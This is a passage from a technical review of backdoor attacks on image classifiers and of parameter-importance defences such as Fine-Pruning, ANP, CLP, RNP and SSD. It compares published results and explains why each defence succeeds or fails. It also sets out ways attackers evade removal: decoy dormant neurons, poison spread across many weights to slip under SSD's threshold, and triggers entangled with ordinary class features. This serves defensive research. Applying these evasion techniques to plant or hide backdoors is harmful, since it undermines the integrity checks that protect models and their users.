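| FIBA | The picture that supplies the amplitudes | Yes |
| SIBA | The whole trigger | No |

### Using one image's trigger on another

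IAD's training makes a trigger created for one image fail on another. SSBA has no such step, so Li and colleagues tested whether its triggers still work when swapped between images. To each test image, they added the noise that the encoder had added to a different image. The ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on faces.

The face backdoor is therefore sample-specific by the formal definition but barely so in practice, since almost any image's trigger works on almost any other image. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because faces resemble one another. They had also aligned and cropped the photographs, so the encoder may have added nearly the same noise to each one. If so, the trigger is close to a fixed, faint one, and removing this backdoor is little evidence that a defence works on triggers that really vary between images.

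The ImageNet backdoor depends much more on matching the trigger to the image. Even there, 23.3% is far above the clean model's rate, which was close to zero. Some of the noise patterns must have enough in common to work on an image the encoder did not make them for.

Li and colleagues also ran the encoder on 1,000 photographs from a different dataset and on 1,000 images of random noise, then gave the results to the backdoored networks. The ASR was at least 99.9% in every case. The networks had evidently learned a general rule about the encoder's output that does not depend on recognising a familiar scene.

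### The shared-feature hypothesis

These results suggest that triggers with different pixels may activate the same internal feature. For example, a neuron might add two inputs. If one trigger raises the first input by 3 and the second by 1, and another raises the first by 1 and the second by 3, both raise the neuron's output by 4. A deep network could combine different patterns this way across many layers. SSBA encourages this because every poisoned image contains the same string and has the same label.

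If this is right, training should leave a common trace in the weights that compute the shared feature. A parameter-importance defence could then find SSBA the same way it finds a patch, without knowing any of the individual triggers. This is still a hypothesis, and Li and colleagues expected the opposite. They argued that a few separate neurons can encode a fixed trigger because it is simple, but that this may not hold for more complicated, varying triggers. They gave this as a reason why SSBA would resist pruning, as it did in their test.

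The best evidence for a shared feature comes from other attacks. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, took 100 pairs of clean and triggered images and measured how the trigger changed the network's internal response at a given layer. For image i, the change is

bᵢ = h(G(xᵢ)) − h(xᵢ),

where h(x) is the list of neuron outputs at that layer. They averaged these changes, subtracted the average from the internal response to each triggered image, and let the rest of the network finish its calculation. If each trigger had its own unrelated internal effect, subtracting one average should not repair many images.

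On CIFAR-10, the correction that Ahlers and colleagues tested raised the share of triggered images classified correctly from 2.5% to 88.1% for IAD, from 3.9% to 89.7% for WaNet, and from 0.4% to 85.7% for BppAttack. The IAD model's accuracy on clean images was 91.3%. For IAD, the correction worked well only at the last of the five points in the network where they tried it. One point earlier, it restored the correct label for just 22.4% of triggered images. The different trigger patterns apparently converge only deep in the network, so a defence that examines early layers could miss them.

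Ahlers and colleagues did not test SSBA. In IAD, WaNet and BppAttack, the attacker normally controls training, which could affect how the network represents the trigger. Their result therefore makes a shared feature in SSBA more plausible but can't establish one.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) also argue, more broadly, that a trigger that is unique in its pixels need not be unique in the network's internal features. They searched for new perturbations that push the internal response in the direction of the original trigger's average effect. Against an IAD backdoor on CIFAR-10, these sent 92.4% of images to the target class, but a standard search that ignored this direction reached 93.6% with the same limit on pixel changes. The new perturbations' success is therefore weak evidence that they use the backdoor's own feature.

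Even a shared feature might not be enough for a parameter-importance defence to work. The average change that Ahlers and colleagues subtracted is a pattern across all the neurons in a layer. It could be concentrated in five neurons or spread over hundreds, and pruning is practical only if the pattern is fairly concentrated.

The feature must also be separate from the ones that the network uses for ordinary images. Zhong and colleagues designed an attack to prevent this separation. Its trigger varies from image to image and changes less than 1% of the pixels, each by a single brightness level. During training, a penalty pulls the network's internal response to triggered images towards its average response to real members of the target class. If the target is "bird", the triggered images would then share the feature that the network uses to recognise birds. Deleting that feature would damage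 the network's ability to recognise birds as well as the backdoor. However, adding the penalty requires control over training, which an SSBA attacker doesn't have.

With the clean twins, a researcher can test the hypothesis on SSBA itself by measuring the trigger-activated change (TAC) of every neuron separately for each image. If the network uses a compact shared feature, the same few neurons should have the highest TAC for most images. If the top neurons change from one image to the next, a defence that deletes a fixed set of them is unlikely to remove the backdoor.

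## How defences use the importance of parameters

Defenders can't measure TAC without the trigger, so parameter-importance defences score neurons or weights in other ways. Each method is based on an assumption about how a backdoor differs from the rest of the network, and that assumption determines which triggers the method should be able to handle.

| Method | What it measures | Data it needs | What it changes |
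|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Activity of each neuron on clean images | Clean images | Deletes the least active neurons, then fine-tunes |
| ANP | Sensitivity to small changes in a neuron's weights | Clean images | Deletes the most sensitive neurons |
| CLP | How strongly a channel could amplify its input | None | Deletes outliers in each layer |
| RNP | Which filters obstruct the repair of a damaged model | Clean images | Deletes those filters |
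| FT-SAM | No score for individual neurons | Clean images | Fine-tunes all weights |
| FIP | Importance of each weight on clean images | Clean images | Fine-tunes, holding important weights in place |
| SSD | Importance of each weight on poison, relative to other data | Some known poisoned images and the training set | Shrinks weights with a high ratio |

Most of the networks in these studies are convolutional. A filter is a small block of weights that the network slides across an image, and its output is called a channel. In these papers, pruning a neuron usually means deleting a whole filter and its channel. ResNet-18, a common test network, has 4,810 such neurons and about 11 million individual weights (Wu and Wang, 2021, *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*).

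### Fine-Pruning: dormant neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built on the finding of Gu and colleagues that some neurons become active only when the trigger is present. The score of neuron k is its average output on N clean images:

sₖ = (1/N) Σ aₖ(xᵢ).

The networks used a common rule, ReLU, that sets a neuron's output to zero when its total input is negative. A neuron with zero output is called dormant. The defender deletes neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy on clean images falls below a chosen limit.

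The deletions have three phases. The first neurons deleted respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so accuracy and ASR don't change. The next respond only to the trigger, and the ASR falls. Finally, the defender deletes neurons used to classify clean images, and accuracy drops. Liu and colleagues tested three fixed triggers, which were sunglasses pasted onto faces, a noise pattern in speech and a Post-it note on traffic signs. The ASR fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were deleted. Fine-Pruning therefore deletes most of the neurons that the clean task can do without, rather than singling out a few that cause the backdoor.

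The defender then fine-tunes the network on clean images to recover lost accuracy. Fine-tuning alone may leave the backdoor in place, because it changes a neuron's weights only if some training image activates the neuron. A neuron that is dormant on every clean image keeps the weights it learned from the attacker's data.

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack that breaks the assumption. The attacker deletes the dormant neurons from a clean network, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then restores the deleted neurons as decoys. The attacker lowers the decoys' biases (constants added to each neuron's input) so that they stay dormant. A defender who prunes by activity therefore removes the decoys first. In the face network, pruning did not affect the ASR until accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23%.

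The attack requires control of training, but it shows that a backdoor doesn't need its own neurons. A neuron can serve both the backdoor and the normal task if, for example, a moderate output means one thing and a very strong output means another. Fine-tuning then has a better chance of removing the backdoor, because clean images activate the shared neuron and training can change its weights.

### ANP: neurons that small changes can wake

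Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) perturbs the network to find hidden neurons. Wu and Wang multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing the values of δ and ξ between −ε and ε that cause the most errors on clean images.

Suppose a backdoor neuron receives a weighted input of 1.0 from a clean image and has a bias of −1.2. The total is −0.2, so the neuron is dormant. With ε at 0.4, the weighted input can rise to 1.4 and the bias can shrink to −0.72. The total is then 0.68, so the neuron is active without a trigger.

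Wu and Wang observed this effect in whole networks. At the same ε, backdoored networks made more errors on clean images than an unpoisoned network did, and most of these errors were predictions of the target class. This happened with both a BadNets backdoor and an IAD backdoor, whose triggers vary between images.

To turn the effect into a defence, ANP gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which scales its weights. It then solves

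minimise over m:  c·L(m·w, b) + (1 − c)·max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b),

where w and b are the weights and biases, L is the average error on clean images, and the maximum is over all permitted δ and ξ. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second is large as long as a small change can wake a harmful neuron, so the optimisation turns that neuron's mask down. Wu and Wang used 500 clean images, set c to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, and deleted every neuron whose mask ended below 0.2. When they left out the second term, no mask came close to zero.

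ANP searches all layers and needs no fine-tuning afterwards, but it can select the wrong neurons. Unpoisoned networks are also somewhat sensitive to neuron perturbations, and Wu and Wang suspect that some sensitive neurons are unrelated to the backdoor. If the perturbation limit ε is too large, ordinary neurons become sensitive and ANP can no longer distinguish them from backdoor neurons.

### CLP: channels that could amplify too much

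A small patch changes little of an image but completely changes the network's answer. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that the channels serving a backdoor must therefore amplify small changes strongly. Their method, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), takes its name from the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K for which

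‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ K·‖x − x′‖

for every pair of images x and x′, where F is the channel's output and the double bars measure distance.

The exact constant is hard to calculate, but the weights give an upper limit. For a channel in layer l, the limit is the largest amplification that its own weights allow, multiplied by the largest amplification of each earlier layer. All channels in one layer share the earlier factors, so the method compares only their own factors, qₖ. It deletes channel k if

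qₖ > μ + u·s,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of q in that layer. With a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and u at 3, the method deletes every channel above 1.6.

CLP needs only the weights, not any images. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs. The best value also depends on the network. It was about 9 for a network called VGG-16, but they found that setting unsuitable for other networks. To support their choice of score, they trained a BadNets network and measured the TAC of every channel. Most of the channels with extremely high TAC also had abnormally high limits. The trigger in that test was a fixed patch, so the result doesn't show that the same holds for other triggers.

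The rule also limits how many channels CLP can delete. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + u²) of any set of numbers can lie more than u standard deviations above the mean, so CLP can delete at most 10% of a layer's channels when u is 3 and about 4% when u is 5. If a backdoor uses a fifth of the channels in every layer, CLP with u set to 3 must leave at least half of the backdoor's channels, however large their weights are.

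### RNP: unlearn, then recover

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence, RNP, that deliberately damages the network to see what survives. RNP first trains the network to make as many errors as possible on a few clean images (500 in the main tests), stopping when its accuracy on them is no better than guessing. This destroys much of the network's clean behaviour but largely spares the backdoor, because clean images don't activate it. The damaged network tends to give every clean image the attacker's target label.

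The second step tries to repair the damage under a restriction. The first step could change every weight separately, but the repair can only turn whole filters down:

minimise over m:  L(m·θ̂), with each mask m between 0 and 1,

where θ̂ stands for the damaged weights and L is again the error on clean images. If the repair could change individual weights, it would simply reverse the damage and reveal nothing. Finally, the defender returns to the original network and deletes the filters with the lowest masks, continuing until the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable.

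According to Li, Lyu and colleagues, the repair reuses backdoor neurons to compensate for the lost clean features, which drives those neurons' masks towards zero. A simpler explanation is that the damaged network labels nearly everything as the target class, so turning down the filters that push towards that class reduces the error.

RNP works only if its first step damages the clean features without damaging the backdoor. Li, Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that clean and backdoor neurons may overlap, and they report difficulties at poisoning rates of 1% or less, where the backdoor is harder to distinguish from clean features. Using 5,000 clean images instead of 500 also reduced accuracy on clean images from nearly 90% to below 30% for some attacks, apparently because RNP deleted clean neurons too.

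### Two relatives that fine-tune

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) introduces FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the network on clean images with an optimiser called SAM, without deleting any of the network. Xu and colleagues describe the method as starting from the idea that backdoor neurons tend to have unusually large weights. At each step, SAM finds nearby weights where the error is higher, then updates the original weights in the direction that would reduce the error there. This favours solutions where small changes in the weights raise the error only slightly, and in FT-SAM it is meant to shrink the largest weights.

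Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP) has a similar aim but scores each weight. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) argue that a backdoored network has to fit both clean and poisoned data, and therefore ends up at a sharper minimum, where the error rises more steeply when the weights change. They measured greater sharpness in networks with four different backdoors than in a clean network. Their theoretical argument is weaker because it compares upper limits on sharpness, and a higher limit doesn't prove higher actual sharpness.

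FIP fine-tunes on a small clean set by minimising

L(θ) + η₁·Σ Fᵢ + (η₂/2)·Σ F̄ᵢ·(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²,

where θ̄ holds the original weights and η₁ and η₂ set the balance between the terms. Fᵢ is the Fisher importance of weight i, which measures how strongly small changes in the weight affect the network's predictions. The middle term penalises sharpness. The last term makes it costly to move weights that matter on clean images, whose importances F̄ᵢ the defender calculates once at the start. Suppose two weights have clean importances of 0.01 and 0.0001. Moving the first by a given amount costs 100 times as much as moving the second, so the fine-tuning mostly changes the second.

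FIP uses importance to decide which weights to protect, while the pruning methods use their scores to decide what to delete. Karim and colleagues say FT-SAM lacks this protection and so loses accuracy on clean images. A faster version of FIP changes only the main scaling factors of each layer's weights. In one layer, it adjusts 256 numbers instead of 819,200.

### SSD: weights that matter more to the poison

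With Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), by contrast, the defender already knows some of the poisoned images. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, designed it for machine unlearning, which makes a trained model forget particular data, such as photographs a person has asked a company to delete. They assume that networks memorise unusual examples in specialised weights. Networks plausibly memorise poisoned images this way, since the images' false labels don't follow from anything else in the data.

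SSD first needs the importance of each weight on a set of images D. In the form that *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) gives, this is

Fᵢ(D) = (1/|D|) Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ)²,

where |D| is the number of images and the sum runs over all of them. The derivative ∂L/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the error on one image changes with the weight. Squaring it stops increases on some images from cancelling decreases on others. In full, Fisher information is a matrix that also contains a value for every pair of weights. SSD uses only its diagonal, with one value per weight.

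The simplest way to forget the known poison, P, would be to set every weight with Fᵢ(P) above zero to zero. Nearly every weight would qualify, and the model would be ruined. Foster and colleagues therefore compare two importances, selecting a weight only if

Fᵢ(P) > α·Fᵢ(R),

where R is the remaining data and α a threshold. Setting all the selected weights to zero would still treat a weight just over the threshold like one far beyond it. SSD instead multiplies each selected weight by

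β = min(λ·Fᵢ(R)/Fᵢ(P), 1),

where λ controls the strength of the dampening. The more a weight specialises in the poison, the closer β is to zero.

In an invented example, α is 10 and λ is 1, and one weight has an importance of 0.08 on the known poison and 0.002 on the remaining data. The ratio is 40, which exceeds α, so SSD multiplies the weight by λ × 0.002/0.08 = 0.025, which reduces a weight of 0.6 to 0.015.

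Now suppose that the backdoor depends on four weights, each used for a different quarter of the poisoned images. Each weight has an importance of 0.08 on its own quarter and zero on the others, so its average over all the poisoned images is 0.02. If its importance on the remaining data is 0.002, the ratio is 10. This does not exceed α, so SSD dampens none of the four weights and the backdoor remains intact. With five such weights, the ratio would be 8, which is below the threshold.

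In practice, Foster and colleagues replace R with the whole training set, T. They can then calculate the second importance once and reuse it for every later request. They argue that this makes almost no difference when the data to forget are a tiny share of the total. For a backdoor, the difference can be decisive. If a share p of the training set is poisoned and the known poison is typical of the rest,

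Fᵢ(T) = p·Fᵢ(P) + (1 − p)·Fᵢ(C),

where C is the clean data. The ratio Fᵢ(P)/Fᵢ(T) can therefore never exceed 1/p. For the first weight in the example, with 0.002 as its importance on clean data, the ratio is about 29 at a 1% poisoning rate but only about 8 at 10%. At 10%, the usual rate for SSBA, no weight at all can exceed an α of 10.

The same arithmetic limits an argument that Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) make for SSD in *Potion*. They point out that undiscovered poison stays in the comparison data, where it could make the backdoor's weights look generally useful. They expect its influence to be small because it is averaged with a much larger number of clean images. This is reasonable at the 0.2% to 2% poisoning rates in their main tests, but not at 10%.

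Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, also proposed a version that doesn't need labels. It replaces the Fisher importance with

Ωᵢ(D) = (1/|D|) Σ |∂‖f(x)‖²/∂θᵢ|,

where f(x) is the list of the network's outputs for image x and ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. A weight is important if small changes to it alter the size of the output. The selection and dampening rules stay the same. Averaging affects this score in the same way, so dividing the poison among four weights again cuts each weight's importance to a quarter.

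The choice of α matters in both versions. When Foster and colleagues used the loss-free version to make a network forget pictures of rockets, values from 5 to 25 worked. At 1, accuracy on everything else fell to 17%, and at 50 the network still recognised 72% of the rockets. SSD can also dampen a weight that the model needs if the weight's estimated importance on ordinary data is close to zero by mistake, because the ratio then becomes huge. Schoepf and colleagues developed a variant, XLF, to reduce this problem.

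### Predictions for fixed triggers

A dirty-label patch fits all of these assumptions. The pattern is absent from clean images, so a neuron that detects it can stay dormant until the trigger appears. The patch is small, so some part of the network must amplify it. Every poisoned image contains the same pattern, so the network can use the same weights for all of them, and SSD's average isn't diluted. All seven methods should do well if the poisoning rate suits them.

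Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, deleted the filters of backdoored networks one at a time and measured how the error changed on clean and triggered images. Some deletions harmed both the clean task and the backdoor, even in a BadNets network. A filter contains many weights, and some may serve the backdoor while others serve the clean task.

### Predictions for sample-specific triggers

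If the shared-feature hypothesis is right, a sample-specific backdoor should be much like a patch backdoor for these methods. The shared feature responds to traces of the encoder, so its neurons can be dormant on clean images, which don't contain those traces. The backdoor also uses this feature for every poisoned image, so the feature's SSD ratio stays high.

If instead separate groups of neurons handle separate groups of triggers, the predictions diverge:

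- Fine-Pruning should be the least affected. Its score comes from clean images alone, so a neuron that serves a hundredth of the triggers looks just as dormant as one that serves them all.
- ANP and RNP have more neurons to find. Each may contribute less to the errors that these methods cause and then repair, so some may keep high masks.
- CLP can remove the backdoor only if the groups together make up a small share of each layer, because of the limit on outliers.
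- SSD should fail first. If n groups of weights each serve an equal share of the poison, every ratio falls to 1/n of its original value. With an original ratio of 40 and α at 10, SSD can cope with three groups but not four.

Fine-Pruning works on the last convolutional layer, so it should still find the feature even if the triggers converge only deep in the network, as Ahlers and colleagues' results suggest they do for IAD.

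Li, Lyu and colleagues counted the neurons that RNP deleted from CIFAR-10 networks: 41 for BadNets, 28 for a blended trigger, 59 for IAD and 92 for WaNet. This suggests that backdoors whose triggers vary between images, such as IAD and WaNet, may involve more neurons, though still a small part of the network. But RNP deleted 103 neurons for the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, which uses a fixed trigger, so a varying trigger can't be the only reason for a high count. The counts also depend on where RNP stops deleting.

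A fainter trigger should be easier for CLP to find. Suppose a channel's output must rise by 10 to activate the backdoor. The channel's Lipschitz constant, which is its maximum amplification, must then be at least 10 divided by the distance between the clean and triggered images. The table uses invented changes to the 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 image.

| Comparison | Change in brightness | Distance | Least amplification |
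|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 27 values by 128 | 665 | 0.015 |
| Faint pattern | All values by 5 | 277 | 0.036 |
| Two different photographs | All values by 60 | 3,325 | 0.003 |

The faint pattern needs 2.4 times as much amplification as the patch. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that attacks which change pixels less need more influential internal features. But the network could spread the extra amplification over many layers. If it has 17 convolutional layers, each would need to amplify the pattern only about 5% more, and no single channel would need to stand out.

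### Predictions for semantic triggers

The last row of the table applies to semantic triggers. A photograph of a green car has no clean copy that differs only in the trigger, so the network only has to distinguish photographs that differ in most of their pixels. It can do this without unusually amplifying any channel, which means CLP is unlikely to find anything.

For the other methods, the result depends on whether the network develops a dedicated detector for the trigger. Suppose one neuron responds only to green cars. A random sample of 500 CIFAR-10 training images contains 0.3 green cars on average, so Fine-Pruning would usually classify the neuron as dormant, and ANP might be able to activate it. Given some poisoned photographs, SSD could also find that the neuron's weights are far more important for those photographs than for the rest of the data.

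The network may not need such a neuron. Suppose it already has one neuron for green surfaces and another for cars, each with an output of 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise. It could calculate the score for "bird" as

3 × green + 3 × car − 5.

A frog on a leaf scores −2, as does a red car, but a green car scores 1. Both neurons are active on ordinary images, and the backdoor exists only in how the network combines them. Deleting either neuron would stop the backdoor, but the network needs one to recognise cars and the other to recognise frogs and leaves. If Lin and colleagues are right about composite triggers, their backdoors work this way.

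Fine-Pruning would keep both neurons because they are active. ANP would have no dormant neuron to activate, and the first step of RNP would damage the two neurons along with the other clean features. SSD would probably leave their weights unchanged too. For example, if a weight has an importance of 0.08 on the poison and 0.02 on ordinary data, the ratio is only 4. A defender could lower the thresholds until these methods affected the neurons, but that would reduce BA as well as ASR.

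Trees labelled "frog" are a less clear case. A tree detector might be mostly inactive on clean images, although trees do appear behind deer and horses. But many of Berta and colleagues' networks assigned unfamiliar images in general to their target class, and a network that does this with "frog" may have no tree detector to delete.

The fine-tuning methods have an advantage when neurons are shared because, as in the attack with decoy neurons, clean images activate the neurons and training can change their weights. These methods can also adjust the connections to "bird" without deleting either neuron. However, a clean set without green cars contains no example that the backdoor causes the model to misclassify, so classification errors won't drive that adjustment. The sharpness penalty in FT-SAM and FIP could drive it instead, if a semantic backdoor makes the minimum sharper at all. In FIP,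 the last term may counteract this penalty because it limits changes to the weights that ordinary cars and frogs need, including those that the backdoor uses.

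## Experiments on removing sample-specific backdoors

Several groups have tested parameter-importance defences on SSBA and other attacks with varying triggers, and the same defence can remove SSBA in one study but leave it intact in another. Some of these groups had designed an attack, some had designed a defence, and others were comparing many of both. They used different networks, datasets and settings, and these choices often affected the results as much as the trigger did.

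### The tests that came with SSBA

Li and colleagues wanted to show that SSBA survives existing defences, so their tests can establish that it beats a defence under some settings, but not that it does so in general. To test Fine-Pruning, they deleted neurons from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, using their ImageNet subset and their face dataset. With 20% of the neurons deleted, the blended attack's ASR was below 10% on both datasets and BadNets' ASR had also dropped sharply, but SSBA's was still above 95%. In a VGG-16 on ImageNet, the blended attack's ASR was below 10% with 60% of the neurons deleted, while SSBA's again stayed above 95%.

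The VGG-16 result is the stronger evidence. When Liu and colleagues introduced Fine-Pruning, they had to delete 68% to 82% of a layer before the ASR of their fixed triggers fell, so surviving a 20% cut is weak evidence of resistance. Li and colleagues also describe only the pruning half of the method. The other half is fine-tuning the network on clean images, which alone sometimes removed SSBA in later experiments.

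Li and colleagues' comparison attacks also leave open whether SSBA was protected because its trigger covers the whole image or because it varies between images. Their blended trigger was a faint copy of the BadNets square, so both fixed triggers occupied one corner. Testing a fixed pattern that covers the whole image would help to show which property mattered. They did adapt such an attack from earlier research on video, using one optimised noise pattern for all images, and its ASR was 99.9%. But the only defence they report trying on it was SentiNet, which looks for the part of an image that contains the trigger.

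They tested SSBA against five defences besides Fine-Pruning:

| Defence | What it looks for | Result on SSBA |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small pattern that sends every image to one class | Recovered only meaningless patterns |
| STRIP | Predictions that stay the same when other pictures are laid over the image | Predictions varied more than for the fixed triggers |
| SentiNet | A region that drives the prediction in all triggered images | Did not find the trigger |
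| DF-TND | A class whose score jumps under an optimised perturbation | The target class did not stand out |
| Spectral Signatures | Training images with unusual internal responses | Clean images had unexpectedly high outlier scores |

To test DF-TND fairly, Li and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings and kept the best. For VGG-16 on faces, Neural Cleanse gave SSBA the highest anomaly score of the three attacks, so it might have flagged the model even though the pattern it recovered was meaningless.

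None of these five methods chooses neurons or weights to delete. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet also assume that all triggered images share a trigger, so their failure on SSBA is unsurprising. Fine-Pruning doesn't make this assumption, because it scores neurons using only clean images. It is therefore the only parameter-importance method in the evidence that SSBA evades defences, and it was tested only once, without the fine-tuning step.

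### Training settings and the patch baseline

Comparing SSBA with BadNets makes sense only if Fine-Pruning reliably removes patch backdoors. Veldanda and Garg (2020) found in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* that it does not. They retrained the face-recognition backdoor with the sunglasses trigger, which Fine-Pruning had originally removed, using different learning rates, batch sizes, starting weights, image preprocessing and optimisers. Under some of these settings, clean images also activated the backdoor's neurons, so those neurons were no longer dormant and Fine-Pruning failed.

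Veldanda and Garg then tested nine backdoors, after searching for the training settings that made each attack most effective. Fine-Pruning reduced the ASR below their generous limit of 20% for only one, a clean-label attack. The ASR of the sunglasses backdoor fell from 100% to 96.0%. On traffic signs, a Post-it note trigger still had an ASR of 99.7% after Fine-Pruning, while the ASR of a colour filter over the whole image fell from 90.1% to 45.5%. In this comparison, the fixed patch was harder to remove than the filter, which changes the pixels of each image differently.

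These figures apply to an attacker who trains the model and can choose favourable settings. In a data-poisoning attack, the victim chooses the settings, usually without considering Fine-Pruning. In either case, one network with a patch and one with SSBA are too few to compare the two triggers, because a different learning rate might have changed the result for the patch.

### The tests that came with CLP

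Unlike the designers of SSBA, Zheng and colleagues were testing their own defence, CLP, and wanted it to work. They compared it with four other methods on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, using ResNet-18 and a default poisoning rate of 10%. They ran SSBA only on Tiny ImageNet because they considered the CIFAR-10 images too small for it. The table gives the ASR that remained on Tiny ImageNet, with BA in brackets, both in per cent.

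| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 (63.0) | 99.3 (57.0) | 57.4 (57.4) | 3.9 (63.1) | 0.6 (62.9) |
| Blended | 99.7 (63.3) | 1.0 (60.0) | 62.2 (59.8) | 0.6 (62.5) | 0.7 (63.1) |
| IAD | 98.3 (61.4) | 89.9 (58.4) | 0.2 (57.0) | 4.7 (61.4) | 8.7 (59.1) |
| WaNet | 99.9 (60.8) | 97.5 (58.0) | 23.7 (53.9) | 87.0 (54.8) | 1.6 (59.5) |
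| SSBA | 99.8 (66.5) | 73.1 (62.7) | 4.7 (62.9) | 1.0 (61.0) | 0.4 (63.5) |

The Fine-Pruning results are the opposite of those reported by Li and colleagues. The method nearly erased SSBA but left more than half of the patch's ASR. Pruning seems to have contributed, since fine-tuning alone left SSBA's ASR at 73.1%. But the blended row gives reason to distrust single figures in this column. Fine-tuning alone reduced that backdoor's ASR to 1.0%, while pruning and then fine-tuning left it at 62.2%, and there is no obvious reason why deleting dormant neurons should protect a backdoor.

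The results for ANP and CLP are easier to interpret because neither method retrains the network afterwards. Both reduced SSBA's ASR to 1.0% or less, and reduced that of the blended attack, which is faint but uses a fixed trigger, to almost the same level. This is roughly the comparison between sample-specific and fixed triggers that the SSBA tests lacked. The variation between SSBA's triggers made no visible difference to the ASR after either defence.

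The CLP result also gives some support to the hypothesis that SSBA's triggers share an internal feature. With its Tiny ImageNet setting, CLP can delete at most about 4% of a layer's channels, yet deleting that fixed set stopped nearly every trigger. If each trigger had relied on a separate group of channels, the essential channels of all those groups would have had to fit within the same 4%. A compact shared feature is the simpler explanation. However, Zheng and colleagues did not test one image's trigger on another image, so the triggers may have been almost interchangeable on Tiny ImageNet, as they were on faces.

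CLP lowered BA more for the attacks with varying triggers. BA fell by 3.0 percentage points for SSBA, 2.3 for IAD and 1.2 for WaNet, but by no more than 0.2 for any of the four attacks with fixed triggers. ANP lowered BA by 5.5 points for SSBA and not at all for BadNets. Neither method quite meets a strict standard of transfer, which requires a similar loss of BA for both kinds of trigger, though many defenders would accept a loss of 3 points to remove a backdoor. The channels used by a varying trigger may overlap more with those used for ordinary images.

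CIFAR-10 gives less support to that idea. There, CLP cost about 0.4 points for both BadNets and WaNet, 1.1 for IAD and 1.3 for a clean-label attack with a fixed trigger. Nor were the varying triggers consistently harder to remove:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| IAD | 21.3 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| WaNet | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

IAD was somewhat harder to remove than the patch for all three methods, and WaNet was easier. ANP's result on WaNet was 0.5% in this table but 87.0% on Tiny ImageNet, a far larger difference than any between the three attacks in the table.

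Zheng and colleagues tuned Fine-Pruning's pruning ratio and ANP's threshold for the best performance. If they judged performance by the ASR, a defender without the trigger could not have done the same, and the figures for these two methods are optimistic. They used the same CLP threshold for every attack on a given dataset, so its success on SSBA did not depend on retuning for that attack. One advantage of testing ANP on SSBA is that Wu and Wang had included IAD but not SSBA in their own experiments, so they had no opportunity to fit the method to SSBA.

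### When fine-tuning does the work

*SoK* (2023), short for "systematisation of knowledge", organises earlier research and compares different kinds of trigger. It also tests Fine-Pruning on SSBA again, this time on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 2%. The researchers deleted various shares of the neurons, then retrained the network for a tenth of the original number of epochs. The ASR of both SSBA and WaNet collapsed even when they deleted no neurons, so fine-tuning alone had removed the backdoors. With more pruning, the ASR stayed at around 10%. A perfect repair would leave about the same ASR on a ten-class dataset if the researchers included images from the target class in their calculation.

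Fine-Pruning also worked on BadNets in this study, although the ASR came close to zero only when it deleted 90% of the neurons. SSBA was therefore no harder to remove than the BadNets patch, but this is not evidence that Fine-Pruning can find SSBA's neurons. The low poisoning rate may also have made SSBA easier to remove. Gao and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network did not learn SSBA at all at a 1% poisoning rate, so a backdoor learned at 2% might be fragile.

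*BackdoorMBTI* (2024), a benchmark covering several types of data, also tests BadNets and SSBA on a ResNet-18 image classifier. The table again gives the remaining ASR, with BA in brackets.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.9 (77.1) | 3.5 (78.4) | 2.4 (70.2) | 13.4 (39.6) |
| SSBA | 99.9 (77.9) | 2.7 (79.3) | 41.1 (27.1) | 2.5 (76.7) |

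Fine-tuning alone removed both backdoors without any loss of accuracy. Fine-Pruning brought ASR down for the patch but left it at 41.1% for SSBA. It also ruined the SSBA classifier, whose BA fell to 27.1%. The benchmark repeats the test under two other conditions. After Fine-Pruning, SSBA had an ASR of 0.03% and a BA of 77.1% under "mislabel", and an ASR of 8.6% and a BA of 71.7% under "noise". The 41.1% therefore looks more like a failed run than evidence that SSBA resists pruning.

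CLP worked better on SSBA than on BadNets under all three conditions, leaving ASRs of 2.5%, 7.1% and 12.5% for SSBA and 13.4%, 20.3% and 49.2% for BadNets. This fits the prediction that CLP should find faint triggers more easily, because a network has to amplify them more. In the main test, CLP also restored most of the correct labels on SSBA, with the network classifying 75.5% of triggered images correctly. Fine-Pruning on BadNets achieved a low ASR and a BA of 70.2%, but the network classified only 24.2% of triggered images correctly, because most triggered images had moved from the attacker's label to another wrong one.

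### Poisoning rates, networks and datasets

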